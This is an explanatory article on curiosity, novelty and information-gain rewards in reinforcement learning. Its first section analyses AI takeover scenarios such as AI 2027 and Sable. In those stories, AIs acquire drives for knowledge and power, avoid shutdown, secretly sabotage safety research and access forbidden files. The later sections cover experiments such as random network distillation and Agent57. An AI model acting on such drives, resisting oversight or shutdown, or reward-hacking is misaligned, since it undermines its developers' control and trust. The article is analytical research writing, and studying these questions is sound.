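# Curiosity, Empowerment and the Idea of an AI That Wants Knowledge for Its Own Sake

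## What takeover stories claim about AIs that want knowledge

In artificial intelligence research, curiosity usually means a reward that a program earns for encountering or learning something new, whatever its task. Empowerment is a related reward for being in a position to affect what happens next. Engineers have used such rewards for decades in programs that play games or control simulated robots, mainly because a program rewarded only for final success can try actions for a very long time before it earns any reward.

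Writers who worry about advanced AI use some of the same words to describe a danger, AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control of the world and people cannot get it back. In some of these stories, a company trains an AI to get results, usually in research, and the AI comes out of training wanting knowledge and the means of getting more, though nobody built curiosity into it. People later become an obstacle to what it wants. Whether that could happen depends partly on how training works, which researchers can study on small systems, and partly on what it means for a neural network to want something.

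### Drives that come from task training

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a widely read takeover story published that April, follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain through a few years of very fast progress. OpenBrain builds a series of AI systems, Agent-1, Agent-2 and so on, and uses each to speed up research on the next. Lead author Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, and his colleagues meant the story as a forecast and wrote two endings. In the darker one, the AIs kill nearly everybody in 2030.

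In *AI 2027*, Agent-1 learns to predict text from the internet and is then trained further to follow instructions. *AI 2027* suggests that this leaves it with a basic personality and some "drives". An agent that understands its task clearly is more likely to complete it, so training gives the model a drive to understand its tasks, much as a builder asks what a wall is holding up before knocking it down. Other possible drives include knowledge, effectiveness and a habit of presenting results in the best light. Apart from the last, none of these sounds sinister.

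By the time of Agent-4, which arrives in September 2027 in the story and outdoes any human at AI research, the list has grown. Its main drives are to write code that runs, spot problems quickly and use computing power carefully. But Kokotajlo and colleagues also name "gain knowledge", "curiosity" and "gain power" as implicit drives that training keeps reinforcing. They roughly summarize what Agent-4 wants as "Keep doing AI R&D, keep growing in knowledge and understanding and influence", and avoid getting shut down. The notes to the scenario define gaining power as increasing one's ability to accomplish a wide range of possible goals. For a system that does research, this might mean getting more processors.

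Knowledge is one item on that list. Agent-4 also wants influence and wants to keep operating, and it has almost no concern for what people prefer. *AI 2027* compares its attitude to the one most people have towards insects. The disaster follows from these traits together, though the plot would run in much the same way without the desire for knowledge. It is much less clear what Agent-4 would do if knowledge were all it wanted, so *AI 2027* only partly supports the claim that a curious AI would be dangerous.

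The notes to AI 2027 describe its remarks about AI drives as speculation, because nobody can look inside a large neural network and read off its drives. Researchers have to infer them from behaviour, and the inferences are controversial. AI 2027 also leaves open whether Agent-4 would care nothing for people, and describes it as quite plausible that Agent-4 would care to some extent.

The same idea turns up in Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), whose second part tells the story of an AI called Sable that is working on mathematics problems near the start. *Why does Sable end up thinking the way it does?*, an online companion page to the book, repeats a passage saying that training has given Sable "tendencies to pursue knowledge and skill", along with habits of probing the boundaries of every problem and never wasting a scarce resource. The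 cause is again training for results. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that training an AI to be effective gives it tendencies that look like wanting from the outside.

In the story, Sable gathers knowledge and skill partly to find new lines of attack on the mathematics, but it gathers more than the problem calls for. It doesn't do this for the joy of knowing things either, so it fits neither the picture of a tool nor that of a scholar, and ordinary words like "curious" don't describe it well.

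### Behaviour, urge and final goal

An agent might have the job of training other models. Its developers give it labelled photographs and ten hours of computer time, and ask for a model that labels new photographs correctly. When the time runs out, an automatic check tests the model on photographs the agent has never seen. The agent's score is the share that the model labels correctly.

Developers could improve such an agent by reinforcement learning (RL). The agent attempts the job many times, and each attempt gets a score, called the reward. An algorithm compares the rewards and adjusts the agent's policy so that choices from the better attempts become more likely. The policy is the learned rule, usually a neural network, that picks the agent's next action, such as opening a file or starting a run.

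The reward in this example is extrinsic because it covers only the task the developers want done. They could have added an intrinsic reward, computed from the agent's own experience, such as a bonus whenever an experiment surprises it. In the takeover stories they don't. The check covers only the finished model, not how the agent spent its ten hours, an arrangement called outcome training here.

Suppose the agent sometimes starts a full-length run straight away and sometimes spends the first hour on small trial runs to see which settings work best. If the trial runs help more than the lost hour hurts, those attempts score higher, and RL makes trial runs more common. After enough training, the agent nearly always experiments first. What has the agent acquired?

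An AI that runs trials to find the best settings for a model has at least acquired knowledge-seeking behaviour, which covers exploring, testing and asking, whatever the motive. Finding the settings may be an instrumental goal, one it pursues because it helps to produce a good model. An agent with that motive would skip the trial runs if it were given the best settings in advance and had every reason to trust them.

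The agent may instead have picked up an urge to do trial runs. Even if it were given the settings, it would still spend the hour on them, because jobs like this one have always triggered trial runs and nothing in it checks what they are for. This is a knowledge drive, a disposition to seek knowledge even where the knowledge cannot help with any other goal. A capability drive is the same kind of disposition toward skill, resources or options. The agent acts on such an urge in the moment and does not plan around it, much as people who bite their nails do not set aside time to do it.

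Knowledge may also have become a final goal, something the agent pursues for its own sake. The agent would then hand in a slightly worse model if doing so helped it answer some question, and it would set aside computer time for questions nobody had asked. It would also have a reason to resist any change that left it less able to learn. Takeover stories depend on this kind of planning ahead. An urge to learn might only make the agent waste some time, but a final goal gives it a reason to care who controls its computer time in the future.

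On an ordinary job, the instrumental agent, the agent with the urge and the agent that values knowledge as an end all do the same thing for the first hour, so nobody could tell them apart from the logs or the score. Giving the agent the settings helps to distinguish them, but less than one would like, because an agent that repeats the tests anyway may simply distrust what it read. Sable's tendencies look most like an urge, at least at the start. Agent-4 is harder to place, because Kokotajlo and colleagues speak of drives in one sentence and of what it wants in the next, and it certainly plans ahead.

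### How a useful goal might become a final one

*AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, gives the fullest argument behind these stories. It examines what goals Agent-3, the predecessor of Agent-4, would have. Agent-3's developers put about 95% of their research effort and experimental computing power into making it more capable.

Kokotajlo sorts the goals Agent-3 might end up with into six groups. It might follow its specification, the document in which its developers wrote its goals and rules. It might follow what they meant by the document, or a distorted version of either. It might pursue reward itself, or proxies, which are goals that correlated with reward during training but don't elsewhere. Or it might end up with something else, such as ideas from science fiction about how powerful AIs behave.

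Kokotajlo discusses curiosity as a proxy goal. Some goals, such as knowledge, power and resources, are useful steps towards almost any other goal. The literature calls them instrumentally convergent because agents with quite different final goals would all converge on them. Kokotajlo's hypothesis adds that these might become final goals themselves. Learning important things is often useful, so an AI might develop a curiosity drive. It might develop a drive to accumulate resources for the same reason. Highly repetitive situations are often traps, where the best move is to break out and try something new, so it might also develop something like boredom.

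In an appendix, he describes how the change would come about, in a story about an AI that starts out as a helpful assistant. Training on long tasks teaches it that a good assistant needs to acquire information and resources and to impress people. At first it reasons each time that to be helpful it needs information, and so goes and gets it. But this reasoning uses computation and sometimes gets in the way, so training gradually makes it rare, while the AI keeps seeking information and resources. In the example of the agent that trains models, the agent would now do its trial runs without thinking about the photographs. Others doubt the last step, arguing that an agent can keep seeking knowledge as long as it is useful without ever valuing it for its own sake.

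Kokotajlo uses "goals" to mean whatever goals and principles best describe a system's behaviour, as distinct from the goals that its internal reasoning represents. This definition suits the evidence researchers can collect, but it makes a strong urge hard to distinguish from a final goal, because both may produce an agent that seems to be after knowledge. Removing the backward reasoning would clearly leave an urge. The appendix does not settle whether it would also leave an agent that makes plans in order to learn.

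Kokotajlo cites a maze experiment as evidence. Researchers trained a tiny neural network to find a piece of cheese in small virtual mazes, always placing the cheese somewhere in the top-right area. When they moved it elsewhere, the network went past it towards the top-right corner. It had learned to go to that corner and then get the cheese, which had earned the same reward in training as just getting the cheese. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization, which means that a system keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. He sees something similar in people, who care about reputation, careers and honesty, though evolution selected their ancestors for passing on genes.

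The maze result is solid support for proxies in general, but much weaker support for curiosity, because the top-right corner was useful in those mazes and is not useful everywhere. Kokotajlo distinguishes proxies that are convergent goals from those that are not. His example of the second kind is an AI that spent its early training on video games and later gets distracted by any score counter on its screen. No experiment in the forecast shows a network learning to value knowledge or resources as a final goal.

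Kokotajlo also objects that convergent goals are "somewhat specific, compared to all other proxies". His point seems to be that a great many goals could go along with reward in training, and curiosity, resources and boredom are only a few of them. One reply is that a goal like learning goes along with reward in nearly every environment, while a score counter does so only in games, so training on a wide mix of tasks should favour learning. But plain obedience is also rewarded in nearly every environment, so the same reasoning favours it. Kokotajlo gives this as the main argument against the whole category, since the goals the developers intended are decent proxies themselves. The outcome then depends on which ideas a network can most easily adopt as goals, and he says predicting that is more an art than a science, "if even that".

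Three members of the AI 2027 team then each estimated the probability that goals in a given group will feature prominently in a true account of how Agent-3 behaves. Several groups can feature at once, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Kind of goal | Kokotajlo | Larsen | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| The written specification | 25% | 5% | 40% |
| What the developers intended | 15% | 30% | 40% |
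| A distorted version of either | 70% | 40% | 50% |
| Reward itself | 50% | 5% | 20% |
| Proxies and instrumentally convergent goals | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Something else | 50% | 90% | 50% |

People are likely to quote the fifth row, but it covers much more than curiosity. It also includes an AI obsessed with score counters and an AI that hoards processors and has no interest in learning anything. None of the three gave a separate figure for knowledge. Their figures also differ so widely (5% against 50% for reward itself) that they are more useful as a record of disagreement than as an estimate.

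In August 2026, in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland said that the scenario has its AIs adopt instrumentally convergent goals as final ones, and that the team gave this outcome "maybe 10% or 20%", noting that he was speaking from memory. This fits with the 50% he had earlier given the wider category, because the scenario makes these goals the top ones and leaves out ordinary proxies. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, suggested that the right answer had not been obvious and that the team had picked something that did not seem totally crazy. Lifland agreed that this sounded about right, and said that any specific guess about an AI's goals is unlikely to come true. That is a fair defence of how they wrote the scenario, but it also means that the appetite for knowledge in the story is one candidate among several, which the team chose partly to have a story to tell.

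### From rewarded results to conflict with people

With the details of plot removed, the stories about Agent-4 and Sable lean on the same chain of steps:

1. Developers reward results.
2. Seeking knowledge improves the results, so training reinforces it.
3. Knowledge becomes a final goal.
4. The agent pursues it beyond the tasks that people assign.
5. This brings the agent into conflict with people.

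Few would dispute that developers reward results. This generally reinforces knowledge-seeking, but only where looking things up or trying things out improves the results. If the developers in the photograph example printed the best settings at the top of every job, trial runs would take an hour and gain nothing, and the same training would make them rarer. So training on thousands of unfamiliar problems, like Agent-4's, reinforces investigation far more than training on routine work with full instructions.

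The move from a reinforced habit to a final goal is the most doubtful link, and the forecast's own arguments and numbers show why. But an AI could seek knowledge against its developers' wishes without valuing knowledge for itself. Suppose the agent that trains models finds a folder with the answers to the final check, and opens it without permission because knowing the answers will raise its score. A final goal would add persistence. If the developers locked the folder, or stopped rewarding scores that came from it, an agent that cared only about its score would have no further use for the contents, but an agent that valued knowledge for itself would still have a reason to look for another way in, and for other folders.

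Going beyond the assigned task can be harmless. An agent that finishes its model three hours early might use the time to find out why the model keeps getting photographs taken at dusk wrong, and its developers might be delighted. They would be less pleased if it ran the same investigation on someone else's machine. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) proposes a way to measure how prone AI models are to escape human control. Its definition of curiosity covers both cases: the drive to explore or seek information "beyond the assigned task or authorised scope". By that definition, an agent is curious if it leaves its task to find a single answer, but not if it runs a hundred experiments within the task. The definition suits people whose job is to spot trouble, but it makes the fourth step part of the word's meaning, so a high score for "curiosity"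 already assumes part of what the stories are meant to show. One of the framework's tests counts how often a model asks a clarifying question when a user's request is ambiguous, which most users would find helpful.

How far an agent strays also depends on how its desire for knowledge combines with its other goals. Kokotajlo describes two ways this could happen. In a weighted compromise, the agent always balances its goals against each other, so a curious agent would do every job slightly less well in order to learn. In an if-else compromise, one goal governs in some circumstances and another goal in the rest, so the agent might do exactly as it was told at work and pursue its own questions only when nobody had given it a task. The three forecasters thought if-else compromises were likely (80%, 90% and 80%) but disagreed about weighted ones (40%, 90% and 80%). An if-else drive for knowledge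 would be harder to detect, because tests made up of tasks would miss it.

Whether a drive to learn leads to conflict with people depends on how strong it is and how much the agent can do. Learning takes computing power, time and access, and people decide who gets them. A mild taste for learning in a chatbot produces digressions. In a system that runs a company's research, as Agent-4 does, the same taste becomes a view about what to study, on whose machines and with whose approval. But the first clash in *AI 2027* comes when Agent-4 secretly holds back part of its work on making AI systems safe, so that the next model will serve its purposes and not OpenBrain's. It would have reason to do this with almost any goal its makers did not share, whether or not that goal involved learning. Knowledge differs as a goal because people are themselves something to learn about, and some hope that a curious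 AI would want to keep them around for that reason.

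## Rewarding novelty and surprise

Since the early 1990s, reinforcement learning researchers have deliberately built something like the drive for knowledge that arises unintentionally in the takeover stories. They do this by rewarding agents for whatever is new to them or surprises them. Their experiments show how this reward changes behaviour and how it goes wrong, and give a few clues about what an agent keeps when the reward stops.

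### Why rare rewards defeat random play

An untrained RL agent tries actions more or less at random, and if no attempt earns a reward, the algorithm has nothing to reinforce. The standard example is Montezuma's Revenge, an old Atari game. The first level has 24 rooms full of traps, and the player guides an explorer through them, collecting keys to open doors. Even a perfect player can go hundreds of moves between rewards.

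In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent that moves at random picks up the first key once every few hundred thousand steps and gets out of the first room once every few million, according to *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018). *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) reported that most published agents at the time had average scores close to zero on the game.

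Researchers deal with this by adding an intrinsic reward at every step:

total reward = extrinsic reward + β × intrinsic reward

In Montezuma's Revenge the extrinsic reward is nearly always zero, but the intrinsic reward gives the agent something to learn from long before it scores a point. The designers choose β, which sets how much novelty counts relative to the task.

### Counting visits

The simplest bonus depends on how often the agent has been somewhere before. The program keeps a tally, N, for each state the agent can be in, such as a room, and pays

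β / √N

each time the agent enters it. The square root comes from statistics. Uncertainty about an average shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so the bonus is largest where the agent has the least evidence about what its actions do.

With β set to 0.1, an agent earns a bonus of 0.1 on its first visit to a room, 0.05 on its fourth and 0.01 on its hundredth. The bonuses for all 100 visits add up to about 1.86. Suppose the exit from a maze gives a reward of 1 and ends the attempt. An agent with 100 steps left would earn more by going in and out of a new side room than by leaving. On its next attempt, another 100 visits to that room would add only about 0.83, so leaving would earn more. In a large world, though, the agent could keep finding new rooms. First visits to 100 of them would earn it 10 in total, and it could put off the exit for a long time.

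Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020) studied this in *Agent57*, using a simulated empty room of 15 by 15 squares with one coin in it. Stepping on the coin gives a reward of 1 and ends the attempt. An agent rewarded only for reaching the coin does best by walking straight to it. With a large enough novelty bonus, the best plan is to avoid the coin and visit every other square, which gets no reward on the task. This conflict would nearly disappear if the agent could pick up the coin and then carry on exploring.

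Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out in 1999 what kind of bonus can never cause this problem. Their method, potential-based shaping, gives each state a fixed number, its potential, and pays the agent the change in potential when it moves from state s to state s′:

bonus = γ × potential(s′) − potential(s)

Here γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number slightly below 1 that RL multiplies rewards by for each step of delay. Leaving the discount aside, if a side room has a potential of 0.3 and the corridor has 0, the agent gains 0.3 by going in and loses 0.3 by coming out, so repeated trips earn it nothing. Over a whole attempt, the intermediate potentials cancel, and every route from the same starting point earns the same total bonus, provided that the potential is zero at the end. The bonus therefore cannot change which policy is best, only how quickly the agent finds it.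 Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that for any bonus on moves between states that lacks this form, some task exists in which it changes the best policy.

Unlike potential-based shaping, a count bonus rewards the agent for entering a state and never penalizes it for leaving. But shaping needs a designer who already knows roughly which states are closer to the goal, and in Montezuma's Revenge that is much of what the agent has to find out.

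A more basic difficulty with counting is that the exact same screen hardly ever appears twice in a video game, so nearly every count would be zero. Bellemare and colleagues replaced the tally with a pseudo-count. They trained a model to estimate how probable each screen is, given the screens so far, and measured how much the estimate rose when the model saw a screen once more. A rise from 1% to 1.98% is what you would expect if the model had seen that screen once in 100 screens, and a rise from 50% to 50.5% is what you would expect if it had seen it about 50 times in 100. Screens that look alike share their counts, so a room does not count as new just because an enemy has moved a little.

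With this bonus, their agent learned within 50 million frames to get through 15 rooms of Montezuma's Revenge consistently. One run reached 6,600 points.

### Paying for surprise

Another bonus sets the intrinsic reward to the size of the agent's error when it predicts what will happen after each action. Familiar places become predictable, so they stop producing a reward.

The hard part of rewarding surprise is choosing what the agent should predict. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, give the example of leaves moving in a breeze. Nobody can predict where each leaf will be in the next image, so an agent rewarded for errors in predicting the image would keep watching the tree, although the leaves do not affect it.

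They trained a network to infer from two successive images which action the agent had taken between them. This requires the network to describe each image by features that the agent's actions affect, such as the agent's position, but not to describe the leaves. A second network predicts the description of the next image from the description of the current image and the agent's action. The bonus is proportional to the squared distance between the predicted and actual descriptions.

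Pathak and colleagues tested a curiosity bonus in a nine-room maze built on the game Doom, where the only other reward was for finding a vest. With the vest 270 steps from the start, the curious agent learned to find it in every run, and the agent without the bonus never did. At 350 steps, the curious agent got a perfect score in 66% of runs, while a version that predicted raw images never succeeded. The curious agent still coped when white noise covered 40% of its view.

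In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), Burda, Edwards and colleagues went further and trained agents on prediction error alone, with no task reward. They did this in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games, and used the game scores only to see what the agents had learned. With features like Pathak's, the agents outscored random play in 75% of the Atari games. In Breakout, where a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, a half-broken wall is less predictable than a whole one, and losing brings the whole wall back, so the agent learned to keep the ball in play. When curious agents controlled both sides of Pong, the rallies grew so long that they broke the software running the game.

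In a few games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, the curious agents did worse than random play, which is already a low bar. Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity is aligned with the score in other games because designers tend to put new sights where they want players to go. Few environments outside games are designed this way.

### The noisy television

A bonus for prediction error has a well-known weakness. If the agent watches a television showing random static, it can never learn to predict the next image, so its errors don't shrink and the bonus doesn't fade.

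Burda and colleagues built a version of this by adding a television to a maze and giving the agent an action that switched it to a random channel. Describing images only by what the agent's actions affect did not help, because the agent itself changed the channel. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents eventually reached the goal consistently.

The problem also arose in Montezuma's Revenge, without an added television. The game software occasionally repeated the agent's previous action at random, so an agent about to cross from one room to the next could not predict whether its next step would take it across. An agent with a prediction-error bonus ended up going back and forth between two rooms.

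Even an agent that maximizes its reward perfectly can fall into this trap, as *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) shows. The paper describes a machine with an alarm that will either ring once, after an unknown delay, or never ring. At the start, the agent must choose permanently between two modes. Inspection mode tells it whether the alarm will ever ring, then turns the display off. Play mode doesn't reveal the answer but keeps the display on, showing random digits and colours that follow a rule the agent already knows. Under a standard count bonus, every optimal policy over 64 or more steps chooses play, because the display keeps producing a greater variety of observations. Bonuses for surprise have the same result. The agent gives up the only fact that waiting can never fully settle, since a silent alarm might always ring later.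 This constructed case concerns ideal policies, not trained networks, but it shows that seeking novelty and seeking knowledge are different aims. Rewarding improvement in predictions, known as learning progress, is one way to bring them closer.

### Random network distillation

Random network distillation, the method in the other 2018 paper by Burda and colleagues, removes chance from the prediction. It works in three steps:

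1. Set up a neural network with random weights, the target, and never train it. For any screen it produces a list of numbers that mean nothing but are always the same for the same screen.
2. Train another network, the predictor, to reproduce the target's numbers on the screens that the agent sees.
3. Pay the agent the predictor's squared error on each new screen.

Neural networks usually make larger errors on inputs unlike those in their training, so a large error suggests an unfamiliar screen. Burda and colleagues tested this by training a predictor on pictures of handwritten digits, with many zeros and a few examples of another digit. Its error on new pictures of that digit fell as they added examples of it. Because the target's output depends only on the screen, a coin toss stops producing reward once both outcomes are familiar, but a television that kept showing new pictures could still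 produce it.

Burda and colleagues compared this bonus with two alternatives on Montezuma's Revenge, using the same RL algorithm, PPO, for all three. The mean scores at the end of training were as follows.

| Player | Mean score |
|---|---|
| PPO, bonus for errors in predicting the next screen | 400 |
| PPO, no bonus | 2,497 |
| Best earlier result, from the pseudo-count agent | 3,700 |
| Average human | 4,753 |
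| PPO, random network distillation | 8,152 |

"Exploration by Random Network Distillation" (2018) reports that its best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level of Montezuma's Revenge. One run visited all 24, finished the level and scored 17,500. Agents with no access to the game score still found more than half the rooms. On Private Eye, however, the method scored 8,666, compared with 69,571 for an average human, and no version scored any points on Pitfall!

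The bonus fades here too, because the predictor keeps training on whatever the agent sees. Once the agent had collected all the points it knew how to get reliably, it often sought out danger, jumping back and forth over a moving skull or slipping between laser gates. Burda and colleagues suggest that such moments are hard to reach and so stay rare in the agent's experience, which means it still gets a bonus for them. To finish the level, the agent had to save two of its four keys for the last two doors, but it rarely did, because opening nearer doors brought rewards sooner.

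### Agent57 and a dial for curiosity

Most agents that did well on the exploration games did badly on others. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues at DeepMind designed Agent57 as a single agent that could play all 57 games in the usual Atari set. It trains 32 policies together, with values of β ranging from zero, for a policy that only plays for points, to values that make a policy strongly exploratory. A separate controller tries out different policies and shifts towards those that score best on the game at hand. In some games it began with exploratory policies and moved to others later in training.

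Agent57 was the first RL agent to beat the standard human benchmark on all 57 Atari games. Its predecessor, which had the same kinds of bonus but no controller, passed the benchmark on 51. Novelty was only part of the reason for the improvement. Skiing was the last game on which Agent57 passed the benchmark, after 78 billion frames. It needed a very long planning horizon because the penalties for missed gates come only at the end. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) describes a successor that needed far less training. On the game Alien, it scored about 84,000 after a billion frames, compared with about 3,000 for Agent57.

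The value function, the part of an agent that estimates future reward, mattered a great deal. When a single network estimated both the novelty rewards and the game points, raising the novelty bonus made even the policy with β at zero, which was meant to ignore the bonus, worse at fetching the coin in the empty room. Using separate networks largely fixed this. The policy probably got worse because the network was overstretched, rather than because the policy had learned to value novelty.

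### Novelty bonuses for language models

Developers of language models now face a version of the Montezuma problem. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes several solutions to a problem, a program checks the answers, and training makes the correct solutions more likely. On a hard problem, all the solutions may be wrong. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, scores each solution relative to the others in its group, so a group whose solutions all fail equally provides no training signal.

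Gao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Navigate the Unknown*, adapted random network distillation to this setting, in a method called i-MENTOR and later IMAGINE. They measured the novelty of each complete solution, because a bonus on every word took more computing and could bias the model towards long solutions. They gave the bonus only to wrong answers, and added it after GRPO had compared the solutions in each group, so that a correct solution would never score lower for being familiar. They tested the method on a 3-billion-parameter language model, using GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and Countdown, in which the model must reach a target number by arithmetic.

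| Test and algorithm | Without the bonus | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, PPO | 80.5% | 81.7% |
| GSM8K, GRPO | 80.8% | 82.5% |
| Countdown, PPO | 55.3% | 59.2% |
| Countdown, GRPO | 67.1% | 71.3% |

These gains are one to about two times the spread Gao and colleagues report, so the bonus probably helps a little. They report a larger improvement, 22.23%, on the harder AIME 2024 competition problems.

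Rewarding novelty in wrong answers encourages a model to produce nonsense. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, warns that a model can raise a word-by-word novelty score by writing incoherently. *ExTra* (2026) therefore rewards novelty only among correct solutions. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) does the same and also caps the bonus at 20% of the reward for a correct answer, to guard against the crowding out seen with the coin. But a bonus for correct answers alone gives no signal when every attempt fails, which is when an agent most needs help. *ExTra* has a separate mechanism for those problems.

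Researchers also measure novelty in different ways. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) lists recent methods, including a count-style bonus on final answers and scores based on meaning. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), which trains models on tasks where no program can check the answer, includes an optional bonus for responses whose internal representations in the model lie far from those of the other responses in the batch.

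The most informative result may come from Punjwani and Goldblum (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*. They added a random network distillation bonus to the reward in DAPO, the strongest standard method they tried. The model's solutions became more varied, but it got slightly worse at mathematics and also did worse on tests of general knowledge. They explain that the reward covers only a narrow slice of what a language model knows, so training cannot detect or repair damage elsewhere.

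They address this by training two models, an explorer and a student, from the same starting point. The explorer receives the bonus only on correct solutions, so a novel wrong solution can't outscore a correct one. A filter then keeps the shortest correct solution to each problem, up to 500 per round, and discards any that loop or run too long. The student learns to imitate these solutions and then trains on correctness alone. With the same amount of RL training, students beat DAPO on average across mathematics tests for all three small models tested, and a single round beat DAPO even when DAPO had four times as many training steps.

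Novelty bonuses have been less useful for language-model agents, which are pretrained and so do not start by pressing buttons at random, as Atari agents do. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) trained agents to answer questions by looking up paragraphs, and gave some of them an extra reward of 0.1 for retrieving a set of paragraphs that no other attempt in the batch had retrieved. Agents with only the task reward improved more. The comparison is not quite fair, because a memory fault stopped the bonus run after 700 of its 1,000 training steps. Still, the paper's explanation is plausible: before any RL, the model already tried 40 to 45 different sequences of searches per problem, which left little for a bonus to add.

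### What remains when the bonus stops

A bonus for novelty or surprise is part of the training program. A count of past visits or a pair of small networks produces a number, which the RL algorithm uses to adjust the policy. The policy itself may never represent novelty. An agent that has always received its bonus by running to the right may have learned only to run to the right. Calling such an agent curious describes how it was trained. Whether it has a drive for knowledge depends on what it does when there is no bonus.

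Pathak and colleagues came close to testing this in Super Mario Bros. They trained an agent on the first level with curiosity as its only reward, then froze its policy and ran it on later levels. The agent kept exploring without the reward, covering a mean distance of 319 on Level 3. An agent trained from scratch on that level with only curiosity reached 12 after the same amount of training, and 42 after more than three times as much. On Level 2, which has a night-time colour scheme, the frozen policy reached only 32. That looks more like a skill tied to familiar scenery than a general tendency to seek new places, though an agent that cannot make out its surroundings will do badly whatever its goal.

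Further training could undo the habit. When Pathak and colleagues let the agent continue training on Level 3, still on curiosity alone, its distance fell from 319 to about 98. The agent couldn't get past a certain point and everything before it was familiar, so it received almost no reward and its policy gradually deteriorated. The researchers compare this to boredom. In the Doom maze, by contrast, they followed curiosity training with training that included a task reward, and the agent learned faster than one trained from scratch with both rewards. Exploring helped the agent find the vest, so the task reward reinforced it.

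None of these experiments tested whether an agent, once its novelty bonus had stopped, would finish its task or look at something new that could not help with it. The coin test in the empty room offers that choice, but only to policies trained with the bonus still on. Exploration can also affect a model that never received a novelty reward. Punjwani and Goldblum's student models solved problems in more varied ways after imitating a few hundred solutions from an explorer that had received one.

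## Rewarding knowledge itself

Novelty and surprise are only stand-ins for learning, as the noisy television problem shows, so some researchers have tried to reward learning itself. This requires a measure of knowledge, and most of them took one from information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty and messages.

### Measuring what an agent has learned

In this approach an agent's knowledge is a list of hypotheses about how the world works, with a probability for each. The probabilities before an observation make up the prior, and the probabilities after it make up the posterior. Bayes' rule connects them, raising hypotheses that made the observation likely and lowering the others:

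posterior(h) = prior(h) × P(observation if h is true) / P(observation)

Information gain is how far the beliefs have moved:

information gain = sum over all h of posterior(h) × log₂(posterior(h) / prior(h))

The base-2 logarithm gives the result in bits. You learn one bit from the answer to a yes-or-no question if you thought yes and no equally likely.

Suppose an agent thinks that either law A or law B governs some material and gives each a probability of one half. It runs an experiment in which a lamp turns red under law A and green under law B, and the lamp turns red. Law A's probability doubles from ½ to 1, so the information gain is 1 × log₂(2), or 1 bit. If the agent repeats the experiment, the lamp turns red again and the probabilities don't change, so the gain is zero.

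Suppose the agent flips a coin that it knows to be fair. An entropy-seeking agent gets more reward for observations it thought less probable. Its reward is log₂(1 / P(observation)), so it gets 1 bit per flip for as long as it keeps flipping. An information-seeking agent gets reward for information gain. Heads is equally likely under laws A and B, so a flip changes none of its beliefs and it gets no reward. If the agent had not known whether the coin was fair, it would have learned something from the early flips, though less each time.

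Most real experiments fall somewhere between the lamp and the coin. Say the lamp has a fault and shows the wrong colour 10% of the time. The average rewards, in bits, are then:

| Observation | Entropy-seeking agent | Information-seeking agent |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect lamp, first run | 1 | 1 |
| Perfect lamp, every later run | 0 | 0 |
| Faulty lamp, first run | 1 | 0.53 |
| Faulty lamp, second run | 0.68 | 0.21 |
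| Faulty lamp, after very many runs | 0.47 | 0 |
| Fair coin, every flip | 1 | 0 |

In each row, the two agents' values differ by the noise, which is the unpredictability that would remain even if the agent knew which law was true. For the faulty lamp, the noise is 0.47 bits on every run.

Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, define information gain slightly differently, as the fall in the entropy (uncertainty) of the agent's beliefs. The two definitions agree on average but can differ on a single observation. If an agent is 90% sure of law A and the evidence brings it back to even odds, its beliefs have moved by 0.74 bits, but the entropy definition gives −0.53 bits because the agent has become less certain. A reward based on entropy would therefore punish the agent for finding out that it had been overconfident.

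### Agents whose only goal is to learn

The theory of knowledge-seeking agents grew out of AIXI, a mathematical model of a maximally intelligent agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI's hypotheses are all the environments that a computer program could simulate, and those with shorter programs get higher prior probabilities. It chooses the actions with the highest expected reward under the resulting mixture. No computer could run AIXI exactly, but researchers can prove theorems about its behavior.

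AIXI still needs somebody to send it rewards. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) keeps the hypotheses but removes the rewards, leaving an agent whose only goal is to explore its world completely. Two versions of this agent match the two columns of the table. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) gives formulas for how each version values a plan. In plain notation, w(h) is the agent's current probability for hypothesis h. P(future if h) is the probability of a given sequence of observations under the plan if h is true. P(future) is the agent's overall prediction, the average of P(future if h) across all its hypotheses, weighted by w(h).

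entropy-seeking value = sum over futures of P(future) × log₂(1 / P(future))

information-seeking value = sum over h of w(h) × sum over futures of P(future if h) × log₂(P(future if h) / P(future))

The agent calculates this value for every plan up to some horizon and follows the best one. For the coin, P(heads if h) equals P(heads) under both laws, so the logarithm in the information-seeking formula is zero.

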